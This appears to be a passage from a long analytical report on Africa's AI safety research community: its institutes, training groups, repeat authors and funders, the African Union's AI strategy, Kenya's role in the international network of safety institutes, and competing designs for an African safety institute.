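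The Equiano Institute had larger ambitions, and Equiano Project's *AI alignment research lab for Africa* sought donations for staff, equipment and workshops. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The AI Governance Fellowship* (2024) lists a fellowship that the institute started in 2024, and Joanna Wiaterek gave Equiano as an affiliation on the white paper in August 2025. These sources don't show whether the institute was still active in late 2026.

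The people who test models in African languages form a third network, with ties to the language-research group Masakhane. They produce the most measurements. *TukaBench* (2026) covers seven African languages, and AfriGuard covers ten.

### Training groups

AI Safety South Africa is the largest of the dedicated training groups by known funding. From January to April 2026, it ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one applicant in 100 got a place. The ten fellows came from eight countries, of which only South Africa and Sudan are in Africa. All eight mentors named in the article worked at institutions outside Africa, such as MIT and Google DeepMind.

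The fellowship supports the claim that Cape Town is a good place to train safety researchers, but it did little to define an African research subject. In its funding proposal, AI Safety South Africa said that fellows would mainly work on topics that fit the Cooperative AI Foundation's objectives. It also hoped to shape the African research agenda and inform the Hub's direction. If it succeeds, researchers trained in Cape Town could bring the priorities of the foundation, which is based in Britain, to the Hub.

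AI Safety East Africa relies on volunteers, and its founders have paid its costs without outside funding. In 2025 it received more than 150 applications and accepted 40 learners, of whom 22 (55%) finished. A shortage of facilitators kept the intake small. The group warned that it might become inactive without help and asked for between $500 and $5,000.

Nigeria and Zambia have newer or smaller efforts. AI Safety Hub Nigeria offers a free four-week online course and wants to open hubs at four to six universities in its first year. AI Safety Zambia, founded in 2026, plans fellowships and an open safety platform for the continent. So far, both groups have announced more work than they have shown results for.

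| Group | Latest sign of activity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Center | Second edition of its index, July 2026 | Active |
| The Hub | Study of harms to women and girls, under way in 2026 | Active, in the second year of three |
| ILINA | Fellows' projects, planned for August to November 2026 | Probably active |
| Research ICT Africa | Policy briefs, August 2026 | Active |
| Language testers | AfriGuard, October 2026 | Active |
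| AI Safety South Africa | Cape Town fellowship, ended April 2026 | Probably active |
| AI Safety East Africa | Courses in 2025 | At risk of closing |
| CASA | Undated appeal for donations | Unclear |
| Equiano Institute | Affiliation on a paper, August 2025 | Unclear |

The date for ILINA comes from *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing written before the projects began, so it shows what ILINA planned. The fellows' papers will be better evidence.

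### A small group of repeat authors

The white paper and the Ireri paper have 31 different authors in total, three of whom (Abungu, Kasaon and Shock) co-wrote both. Seven of the white paper's authors, including the first three, were from the Global Center.

A wider count can include ten more works on AI safety in Africa or the Global South. They are two earlier papers by Abungu and colleagues, two essays for Brookings, G. Chege's ILINA critique of the African Union's AI strategy, Orembo's essay, Gitau's thesis, the policy study by Iluobe and Selvan, and the language benchmarks AfriGuard and UbuntuGuard. The 12 works have at least 44 authors, counting only the two benchmarks' lead authors and Segun. Eight of these 44 people wrote more than one of the works.

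| Author | Works out of 12 | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Cecil Abungu | 5 | ILINA, University of Cambridge |
| Sumaya Nur Adan | 3 | University of Oxford, CASA |
| Joanna Wiaterek | 3 | Equiano Institute |
| Mark Gitau | 2 | ILINA, the Hub |
| Stephanie Kasaon | 2 | AI Action Lab, DAIvolve Technologies |
| Chinasa Okolo | 2 | Technēcultură |
| Samuel Segun | 2 | Global Center |
| Jonathan Shock | 2 | UCT, the Hub |

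Some of these people work closely together, as their Brookings essays show. Wiaterek's *publications* lists one essay written with Abungu and Okolo and another with Adan and Jared Perlo. Abungu is the most frequent author by a clear margin.

This count is a poor guide to influence because it counts a short essay the same as a nine-author paper. It also leaves out most of the language testers, and Adams appears only once despite heading the Global Center and co-leading the Hub.

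### Whether the groups check each other

Separate groups do reuse some of one another's work. In their white paper, Segun and colleagues cite a critique by Chege, who is not one of their co-authors, when they say that the African Union's strategy gives too little attention to technical safety measures. But many of their other African citations are to their own work, including a book by Adams, an essay by Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, and a report by Alayande, Segun and Junck.

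The white paper also influenced Azime and colleagues, but Segun was part of that team. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, by Iluobe and Selvan, is a better example of reuse by outsiders, since neither of them wrote any of the other 11 works, though they thank Okolo and Shock for comments on a draft.

In the evaluations paper, by contrast, Ireri and colleagues thank ILINA researchers and Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, for feedback on a draft. The one outside reader they name is therefore from the Western field. This is close to what Hountondji means by "vertical" discussion, though any paper on frontier AI would benefit from a good reader at DeepMind.

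These works reuse earlier work much more often than they correct it. None of them corrects the white paper's claim about Kenya's 2022 election or disputes the 2026 definition of severe risk. The researchers who wrote both main papers may have discussed the definition privately, but a newcomer needs to see the argument in print.

The researchers who test models in African languages are best placed to change this, because their results are easiest to repeat. TukaBench and AfriGuard both cover Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. TukaBench combines prompts from an existing benchmark with new ones that people wrote, while AfriGuard used an AI model to write its prompts. Researchers could run the same models on both benchmarks in those five languages. If the models ranked differently on each, the two teams would have to work out whether the method of writing prompts was responsible.

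A shared record of harms would also give separate groups the same cases to check. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that Okolo told a meeting in India in February 2026 that searching an incident database for "Africa" led to material on African Americans. AI Safety Zambia wants to collect reports of harm from the public, but a useful record would need people in many countries and a common way to verify each case.

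That meeting was a good sign for the community. ILINA and AI Safety South Africa helped organise it, and the speakers included Shock, Okolo, Mark Gaffley of the Global Center and Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy. Research ICT Africa's *RIA at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) had described the session as focusing particularly on catastrophic risks and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Thigo instead argued that for Africa the existential dangers are the immediate ones, to democracy, social harmony and people's agency. This disagreement between the two networks would be worth continuing in papers.

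The African groups are also building ties beyond the continent. The Global Center and Masakhane's African Languages Hub belong to a network of 15 organisations from Africa, India, Latin America and elsewhere that launched at the same summit. The Global Center calls it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, while what appears to be the same launch is listed in Research ICT Africa's programme as a network on "AI Safety & Evaluations". These are the "horizontal" ties that Hountondji wanted, but on a larger scale, which makes it more likely that any new field will belong to the Global South as a whole.

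### How many people there are

An organiser of AI safety courses in Nigeria has written that the people doing such work in Africa can be "counted on two hands". This is too low if it means everyone who has worked on the subject, because the Ireri paper has nine authors, and AI Safety South Africa's executive director, strategic director and fellowship research manager bring the total to 12.

The claim is more plausible if it counts only people who live in Africa and research catastrophic AI risk full time. Abungu and Okolo have posts abroad or with international bodies, Shock runs a university-wide AI programme, and many of the others have day jobs or are finishing degrees. No published survey counts full-time researchers, so the number could be above or below ten. The claim is also understandable because the same eight authors keep appearing in the literature an outsider would read.

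| Who counts | Number |
|---|---|
| People on more than one of the 12 works | 8 |
| Authors of the paper on severe risks | 9 |
| Authors of that paper and the white paper | 31 |
| Authors of the 12 works | At least 44 |
| Fellows who researched the Lawyers Hub's African governance index | 97 |

The last figure covers AI governance in general, as does the fellowship reported in The Guardian Nigeria's *Over 50 pan-African fellows inducted to strengthen AI ethics and governance*. Such programmes probably include a few hundred people in total, though some would be counted twice. That would be enough for what Kuhn called a specialty, but most of them work on ethics, rights and regulation and may not consider themselves safety researchers.

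The Global Center's network of more than 140 index researchers is also a poor measure of the African community, because those researchers covered countries around the world. Course registrations are an even worse measure, because many people sign up for a free course and never do research.

### Who pays

Two foreign governments pay for much of the agenda-setting work. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) fund the observatory, the index and the Hub through their joint programme, AI4D. AI4D lists the white paper, which has an IDRC co-author, as an output of the observatory. IDRC and FCDO also supported Shock's part in the Ireri paper.

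The Hub is the twelfth AI4D laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to specialise in policy and governance. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* gives no budget for the Hub. The more than five million Canadian dollars it mentions is for a separate alliance to study which AI tools work in poorer countries.

The training groups rely more on donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Its donors have paid for much of Western AI safety. Many grants come through Manifund, a website where people describe projects and donors choose which to support.

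| Recipient | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety South Africa | Open Philanthropy | $117,000 | General support |
| AI Safety South Africa | UK AI Security Institute | $134,000 | Research on evaluations |
| Cape Town fellowship | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 | Running the fellowship |
| Cape Town fellowship | Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000 pledged | Running the fellowship |
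| ILINA | Manifund | $12,000 per fellow requested | Stipends and travel on top |
| AI Safety East Africa | Its founders | Not stated | Courses in 2025 |

The Cape Town fellowship cost about $20,500 per person, or roughly $205,000 for ten people. AI Safety East Africa's largest funding request was $5,000, about a quarter of the cost of one fellow. The amounts are not quite comparable, because the fellows did research for three months and the East African learners took an introductory course. But a small grant that would barely change the size of the Cape Town programme could decide whether the East African group survives.

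Stipends elsewhere in the field influence what the ILINA Program tries to pay its fellows. It offered $5,000 per fellow for 2026, but asked Manifund's donors for $12,000 each to match other fellowships on existential risk. A donor approved a grant, which would go through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that handles money on ILINA's behalf. Higher stipends could keep good graduates in safety research, but they would also make ILINA more dependent on the donors who can afford them.

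The British government funds both networks. The FCDO pays for the Hub, and the UK AI Security Institute funds evaluation research at AI Safety South Africa, which also completed four paid tasks for the institute. A change in British policy could therefore affect both the Hub's broad agenda and the South African group's technical training.

Technology companies contribute too. Google paid for the first run of the Global Center's course on the economics of AI, and Meta partnered with the center on a study of AI regulation in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. Meta's director of privacy policy for that region sits on the center's advisory board. There is no evidence that these ties changed any finding, but the center should be especially open about them when it advises governments on regulating these companies.

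### Foreign money and African leadership

At the Hub's launch, UCT's vice-chancellor, Mosa Moshabela, said that Africa must secure its future in AI "on its own terms". Officials from Britain and Canada also gave opening speeches. The obvious objection is that African research cannot be independent if foreign governments fund it, because researchers who need the next grant will avoid subjects the funders dislike.

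IDRC replies that its programme lets experts in developing countries design and lead their own solutions. The research gives mixed evidence of whether this happens in practice. The white paper's section on foreign influence discusses American and Chinese companies but does not examine aid donors in the same way. On the other hand, British aid helped to pay for research in which Ireri and colleagues criticise safety tests designed in Western settings, although Britain has one of the best-known testing institutes.

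African projects face a practical risk because a donor in California or London may lose interest in them long before it stops funding researchers nearby. Western AI safety also depends on a few donors, so supporters can fairly answer the charge of hypocrisy by saying that African researchers should not have to meet a stricter standard, but this does not remove the risk.

Who makes the decisions is a better test of African leadership than who pays. People with UCT and Global Center posts run the Hub. iAfrica describes a consortium that wants to develop "decolonial, rights-based and Pan-African" ways to govern AI. A researcher at the University of Bremen in Germany coordinates it, and Strathmore University in Nairobi is an associated academic partner. The Hub has a stronger claim to African leadership than the consortium, even though both may study similar subjects.

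Other leading researchers besides Abungu also have foreign affiliations. Adams became executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge in January 2026. Fola Adeleke, the Global Center's executive director, became an assistant professor at Saint Mary's University in Canada in August 2025. Such posts bring contacts and job security that small African centres can't always offer. But if the most senior people need jobs abroad to have secure careers, the African institutions are not yet providing the posts that the fifth test requires.

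Training can add to the problem when it leads people to jobs abroad. ILINA lists fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI among its alumni's successes, and AI Safety South Africa mentions someone who joined BlueDot Impact, a training organisation in London. These are good outcomes for them, and some may return or work remotely. A group that wanted to build an African field would also report how many of its graduates found research jobs on the continent.

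The institutions therefore only partly pass the fifth test. Research ICT Africa has lasted, ILINA has run for about four years, and the observatory and index survived a move between organisations. But the Global Center's three largest projects depend on the same two foreign funders, and the Hub's plan runs only to 2028. South Africa's science department also funds the center, and a larger contribution from it or from universities would make the work more secure. AI Safety East Africa, which has the least foreign money, is the closest to shutting down.

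### How the leader changes with the measure

| Measure | Leader | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the broad agenda | Global Center | Much of its agenda comes from responsible AI |
| Research on severe risks | ILINA | Its main paper proposes criteria but tests no risk against them |
| Testing in African languages | Researchers close to Masakhane | AfriGuard's two lead authors work in Germany |
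| Reaching policymakers | Global Center | Its best-known work is on rights and governance, with safety as one part |
| Teaching large numbers | Global Center | Registrations say little about what people learned |
| Training safety researchers | ILINA by length of record, AI Safety South Africa by known funding | Many graduates go on to programmes abroad |
| Controlling money | IDRC and the FCDO, with effective-altruist donors for training | They choose which projects to fund but do not run most of them |

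The Global Center's lead is clearest on policy. Adams was a lead drafter of the African Union's AI strategy, and the center runs the secretariat of a network of policymakers from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda, India and Indonesia. ILINA has nothing comparable, though it puts advice to African policymakers first in its 2026 list of research areas.

ILINA also clearly leads severe-risk research, mostly because it has few rivals. Abungu and colleagues were writing about catastrophic risk and the Global South in 2023, before the Global Center existed. The Hub could overtake ILINA, but as long as the two organizations share four of the Ireri paper's authors, little more might change than which affiliation those authors list first.

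Individuals lead the research more than institutions do, judging by who speaks for it in public. Okolo and Shock spoke at both the Hub's launch and the meeting in India. Adams has the most official influence, Segun led the white paper, and Abungu has written the most on catastrophic risk. Shock is the strongest link between the networks, as a co-author of both main papers and co-leader of the Hub who also has a role in the Cape Town fellowship. At the launch, Shock said global safety work had concentrated on existential risks and far less on disinformation, surveillance and jobs in Africa. Five months later, Shock was a co-author of the paper that set the threshold for severe risk at thousands of casualties.

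## Official bodies and the proposed African safety institute

A government or continental body could give African safety research the authority to test AI systems, officials who have to act on the results, and a voice in international negotiations, none of which a grant can provide. The African Union and several governments have made such promises since 2024, but so far they have done more to secure a voice in negotiations than to set up any testing.

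### The African Union's strategy

The main official plan is the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which runs from 2025 to 2030. In its section on safety, the Union promises five actions:

- An expert group on what AI means for peace and security in Africa.
- Training for member states on the same subject.
- A centre of excellence on AI safety and security, to study risks online and risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure.
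- Stronger national cybersecurity.
- An annual conference on AI safety and security.

Segun and colleagues also point to the strategy's commitment to adopt technical standards for safe and secure AI across the continent, the 11th of its 15 areas for action. None of the five actions involves writing such a standard.

The African Union starts with a narrow definition of safety, calling a system safe and secure if intruders cannot get in, no data leaks out, and somebody finds and fixes any breach quickly. An AI medical assistant that recommended the wrong dose of a malaria drug could meet that definition. The Union then lists wider threats, including scams, illegal surveillance, fake media that damage trust in politics, and physical danger as AI enters infrastructure and weapons. It took this list from a British government paper, so part of its account of the risks originated outside Africa.

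Grace Chege of the ILINA Program criticised the strategy in a September 2024 article, asking in the title whether its safety proposals were concrete or "high-tech hype". Drawing on her article, Segun and colleagues argue that the Union recognises disinformation as a risk but puts little emphasis on technical measures such as detection systems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that the strategy endorses transparent AI without enough detail on how to achieve it.

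A continental strategy can reasonably leave such details to specialists. But the African Union planned to give much of the analysis to its centre of excellence, so Chege's criticism becomes more serious the longer the Union takes to set it up.

### What the Union had delivered by December 2026

| Promise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expert group on peace and security | Set up in March 2025 |
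| Annual conference on AI safety and security | No sign of one; the Union chose a general AI conference |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | No sign that the Union has chosen one |
| Technical standards | No sign of a continental standard |

The Union kept its promise on the expert group, which it had begun to plan before the strategy came out. Its Peace and Security Council, the body that deals with conflicts, asked for the group in June 2024. The group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to discuss its plans, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Samson Itodo, who has written about AI and the integrity of African elections, chairs the group. Its main task is to develop a Common African Position on AI, which governments could use in international talks. The position was still unfinished in April 2026, and there is no sign of a final version since.

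Broader events seem to have replaced the safety conference. In February 2026, African leaders decided to make the AI for Africa Conference annual, after the first was held in Cape Town in September 2025. PIDA, the African Union's infrastructure programme, also announced a general dialogue on AI for February 2026. Either event could include a session on safety, but neither is the specialist meeting that the strategy describes.

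The same summit endorsed Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the Union's champion for AI. Iluobe and Selvan had rated Ethiopian leaders' speeches low on safety in their study, so the choice looks odd to anyone who hoped the Union would put safety first.

The Union set a deadline of the end of 2026 for choosing its centres of excellence. It plans to review the whole strategy in 2027 and begin the main projects in 2028, so a safety centre chosen during the review could still start on time.

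In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) describe the Peace and Security Council's April 2026 session as the start of a shift from the enthusiasm of 2024 to greater caution about AI. The Council called for African control of AI technology and meaningful human control over its use. Dersso and Habu want it to examine more closely autonomous drones, job losses, data centres' use of energy and water, and biometric surveillance. Segun and colleagues raise similar concerns in their white paper.

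Dersso and Habu also warn that different parts of the Union are developing AI policy separately. As a result, a research team that found dangerous errors in a medical chatbot would not know which office should receive the results, or whether anyone there had to respond.

### Kenya's seat in the international network

Kenya has been in the international network of AI safety institutes since the network launched in November 2024, although it has no institute of its own. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Italy and Germany had been potential members, but in September 2024 the US secretaries of state and commerce confirmed that Kenya would take the final place.

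In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", so a country without an institute could join. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, represented the country at the launch. The members agreed to work on AI-generated content, tests of general-purpose models and risk assessments for advanced systems, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

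In December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's new role as coordinator. The name no longer includes "safety", and the members now concentrate on how to measure what AI systems do. This focus is more useful to a researcher comparing a model's answers in English and Kiswahili than to one studying deployment risks.

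The network completed its first guide to good practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide's advice on choosing a test, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping proper records. The guide is for independent evaluators, so a group in Lusaka can use it even though Zambia is not a member of the network.

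Institutes in Singapore, Canada and France also published papers on open questions. The French paper recommended that evaluators short of time, money and expertise start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Ireri and colleagues had given African evaluators much the same advice in February. Kenya was well placed to write a paper on this subject, but a country without an institute has few staff to do so.

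### Whether Africa is excluded

*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, May 2025) described Africa's exclusion from the network's discussions as a critical gap. Taken literally, this was wrong, because Kenya had joined as a founding member six months earlier and its team was grading Kiswahili replies in the network's joint test at about the time the paper came out. Stephanie Kasaon, a member of that team, is among the people thanked in the paper for comments.

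They probably meant that the continent as a whole is not represented there, which is true. Kenya represents its own government, and the African Union is not a member, while the European Union is. Three of the ten members are European (the European Union, France and Britain), and only Kenya is African. Orembo writes, more accurately, that very few countries from the Global South take part.

A country that cannot run its own tests also gains less influence from membership. In the joint test, Kenya supplied judgement about language while Singapore ran the models. Orembo welcomes Kenya's membership and its Communications Authority's scheme for supervising new AI applications, but argues that the country still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier systems.

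### Seats in reports and at the United Nations

Africans have had a fair share of the seats on some advisory bodies. Representatives from Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya were among the advisers to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. In October 2023, the UN secretary-general appointed Thigo to an earlier advisory body on AI. Six of that body's 39 members were African, InterMEDIA reports. That is 15%, slightly below Africa's 18% share of the world's population, as counted by the African Union.

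African researchers can influence the UN's current scientific panel without being members if they produce results it can use. Orembo wants evidence from African researchers and civil society groups to inform the panel's future assessments.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, shows that attending such meetings gives African countries limited influence. The safety session was about making national rules compatible, which did not require delegates to agree on what safety means. A South African speaker asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister argued that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, the evidence about its risks is too. Orembo expects the UN's staff to rely on background work by outside groups before the next round in New York. An African institute that submitted test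 results at that stage would have more influence than a delegate who made a general complaint.

### Four designs for an African institute

Timcke made the earliest of the four proposals in the December 2024 essay *Towards Tech Self-Determination*. The others are by Wiaterek and colleagues, Segun and colleagues, and Orembo. All four come from a small circle of people. Timcke, Wiaterek and Abungu co-wrote the white paper with Segun, and Orembo works at the same think tank as Timcke. None of the proposals gives a cost.

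| Proposal | Host | Main tasks | Access to models | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timcke, December 2024 | Not named | Study how AI changes power and work; examine supply chains; align national policies | Accepts that African bodies struggle to test frontier models before release | No power to make companies disclose anything |
| Wiaterek and colleagues, May 2025 | Africa AI Council for a working group; open for a permanent task force | Advise the Council; check that models in use meet safety standards | Risk information shared through international forums | The Council exists mainly to promote AI |
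| Segun and colleagues, August 2025 | Not named | Test African-built models; research risks; develop policy | Would seek computing power to test frontier models | Starts with local models when most AI is imported |
| Orembo, July 2026 | African Union | Test imported systems in African languages and settings | No plan for getting it | Relies on an organisation that is behind on its own promises |

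Timcke has the broadest ambitions for the institute, which would ask companies how they built a system, what they designed it to achieve and why it reached particular decisions. Timcke worries that companies could use it to make their plans look respectable. The bigger danger is probably that companies would ignore the institute, since Timcke proposes no law requiring them to answer.

The plan by Wiaterek and colleagues would be the quickest to start. It begins with a working group of existing African experts, which they say could be brought together at once, whereas building national AI governance can take two years or more. The group would sit inside the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, set up to help the continent build an AI industry. A summit in Kigali endorsed the Council in April 2025. A permanent task force would follow the working group,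 perhaps building on existing groups such as Abungu's ILINA.

Wiaterek and colleagues themselves expect the Council to avoid heavy regulation. A council trying to attract AI companies may not welcome a task force that calls one of their models unsafe. There is no sign that the Council has convened the working group.

Segun and colleagues propose an institute that would serve both African governments and international talks. Its first task would be to test models built in Africa, and it would examine frontier models only once it had the computing power. This order fits badly with their own argument that Africa depends on foreign technology. If money were short, testing one American model that hundreds of clinics use would protect more patients than testing a local model with few users.

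Orembo's design fits the evidence best because it focuses on imported systems and the places where people use them. It would also mean that 54 countries don't each have to build a laboratory. But the African Union leaves its members responsible for carrying out the AI strategy. If a continental laboratory found that a chatbot mistranslates drug names in Oromo, Ethiopia's government would still have to decide whether to stop using the chatbot.

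Government purchasing rules could give the laboratory's results some practical effect without a new law. Digital Watch reports that participants at the February 2026 meeting in India suggested guidelines that would make safety tests part of government purchases. A health ministry could refuse to buy any assistant that had not passed the laboratory's test in the languages its patients speak, which would create regular demand for the research.

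### Access and cost

In Brookings' February 2025 webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Chege said the main obstacle to testing is that the leading companies alone decide which parts of a model to release and, in some cases, who may use them. Governments that treat AI as a national security matter may push companies to share less, and an African country could lose access by choosing the wrong ally. Orembo added that even the established safety institutes rely on voluntary arrangements with companies.

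The white paper by Segun and colleagues proposes an annual African Union forum that would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all its members. This would partly make up for the weak bargaining position of individual countries such as Malawi, because companies would find it harder to ignore customers across the whole continent than those in one country.

Much of the work needs no special access, though. The AfriGuard team, for example, tested commercial models after their release. Early access matters when an institute wants a company to fix a dangerous fault before launch, or wants to study a model without its safeguards.

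A useful start would also cost a modest amount. At the rate in the earlier clinical example, writing 250 test cases in each of 25 African languages, the minimum in the white paper's plan, would cost about $104,000, not counting other staff and computing. Tests of cyberattacks or biological weapons would need much more expensive specialists, but an African institute could leave those tests to the institutes that already run them.

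The savings from sharing an institute are a stronger argument for a continental one than conditions in Africa, because a laboratory designed for those conditions could also serve the Caribbean. At the same webinar, Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies listed the Caribbean's problems as missing data on Creole languages, dependence on foreign systems, threatened call-centre jobs and power cuts.

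### The Hub and the new national centres

The Hub opened a month after the white paper appeared. It fills one gap that Segun and colleagues had described, the lack of any African research and policy centre devoted to AI safety. It also plans to red-team African-trained models, which matches the first task they gave the institute they proposed.

But the Hub is a university project with foreign funding and a three-year plan. It has no known mandate from the African Union or any government, and no seat in the international network. It therefore falls short of the three later designs and comes closest to Timcke's, which requires no official host. The African Union could change this at little expense by naming the Hub its centre of excellence on AI safety and security. That would give the Hub an official client and meet a commitment the Union has made that is due soon.

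Eswatini, a country of little more than a million people, has moved faster than the African Union. Its standards authority and a partner, AICE Africa, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on October 27, 2026, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). They want to build Africa's capacity to assess and certify AI systems. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that one aim is to depend less on outside assessments. A standards authority already knows how to write specifications and certify products against them, which is where the African Union's plan has made the least progress. The testing laboratory was still only a proposal at the launch.

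Other governments have announced bodies with wider purposes. Whitehead's *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (2026) calls Rwanda the first African country with a dedicated AI institution, although Ethiopia already had an Artificial Intelligence Institute, which the Peace and Security Council planned to visit in April. Rwanda's agency could still be a valuable user of safety research, because Rwandan clinics are due to be the first to receive the AI tools from the Gates Foundation and OpenAI. In Nigeria, the communications minister, Bosun Tijani, launched a vision for a National AI Trust in June (Whitehead, *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust*, 2026).

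Kenya may build on its seat in the network by leading an African safety institute. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported in September that discussions had gained momentum after President William Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France held a session on AI safety at a summit in Nairobi. France has a testing institute and Kenya has experience of the joint test, so the two could start sooner than a new continental body. But other African governments would have less reason to fund an institute that answered to the Kenyan government, and some might not trust its results.
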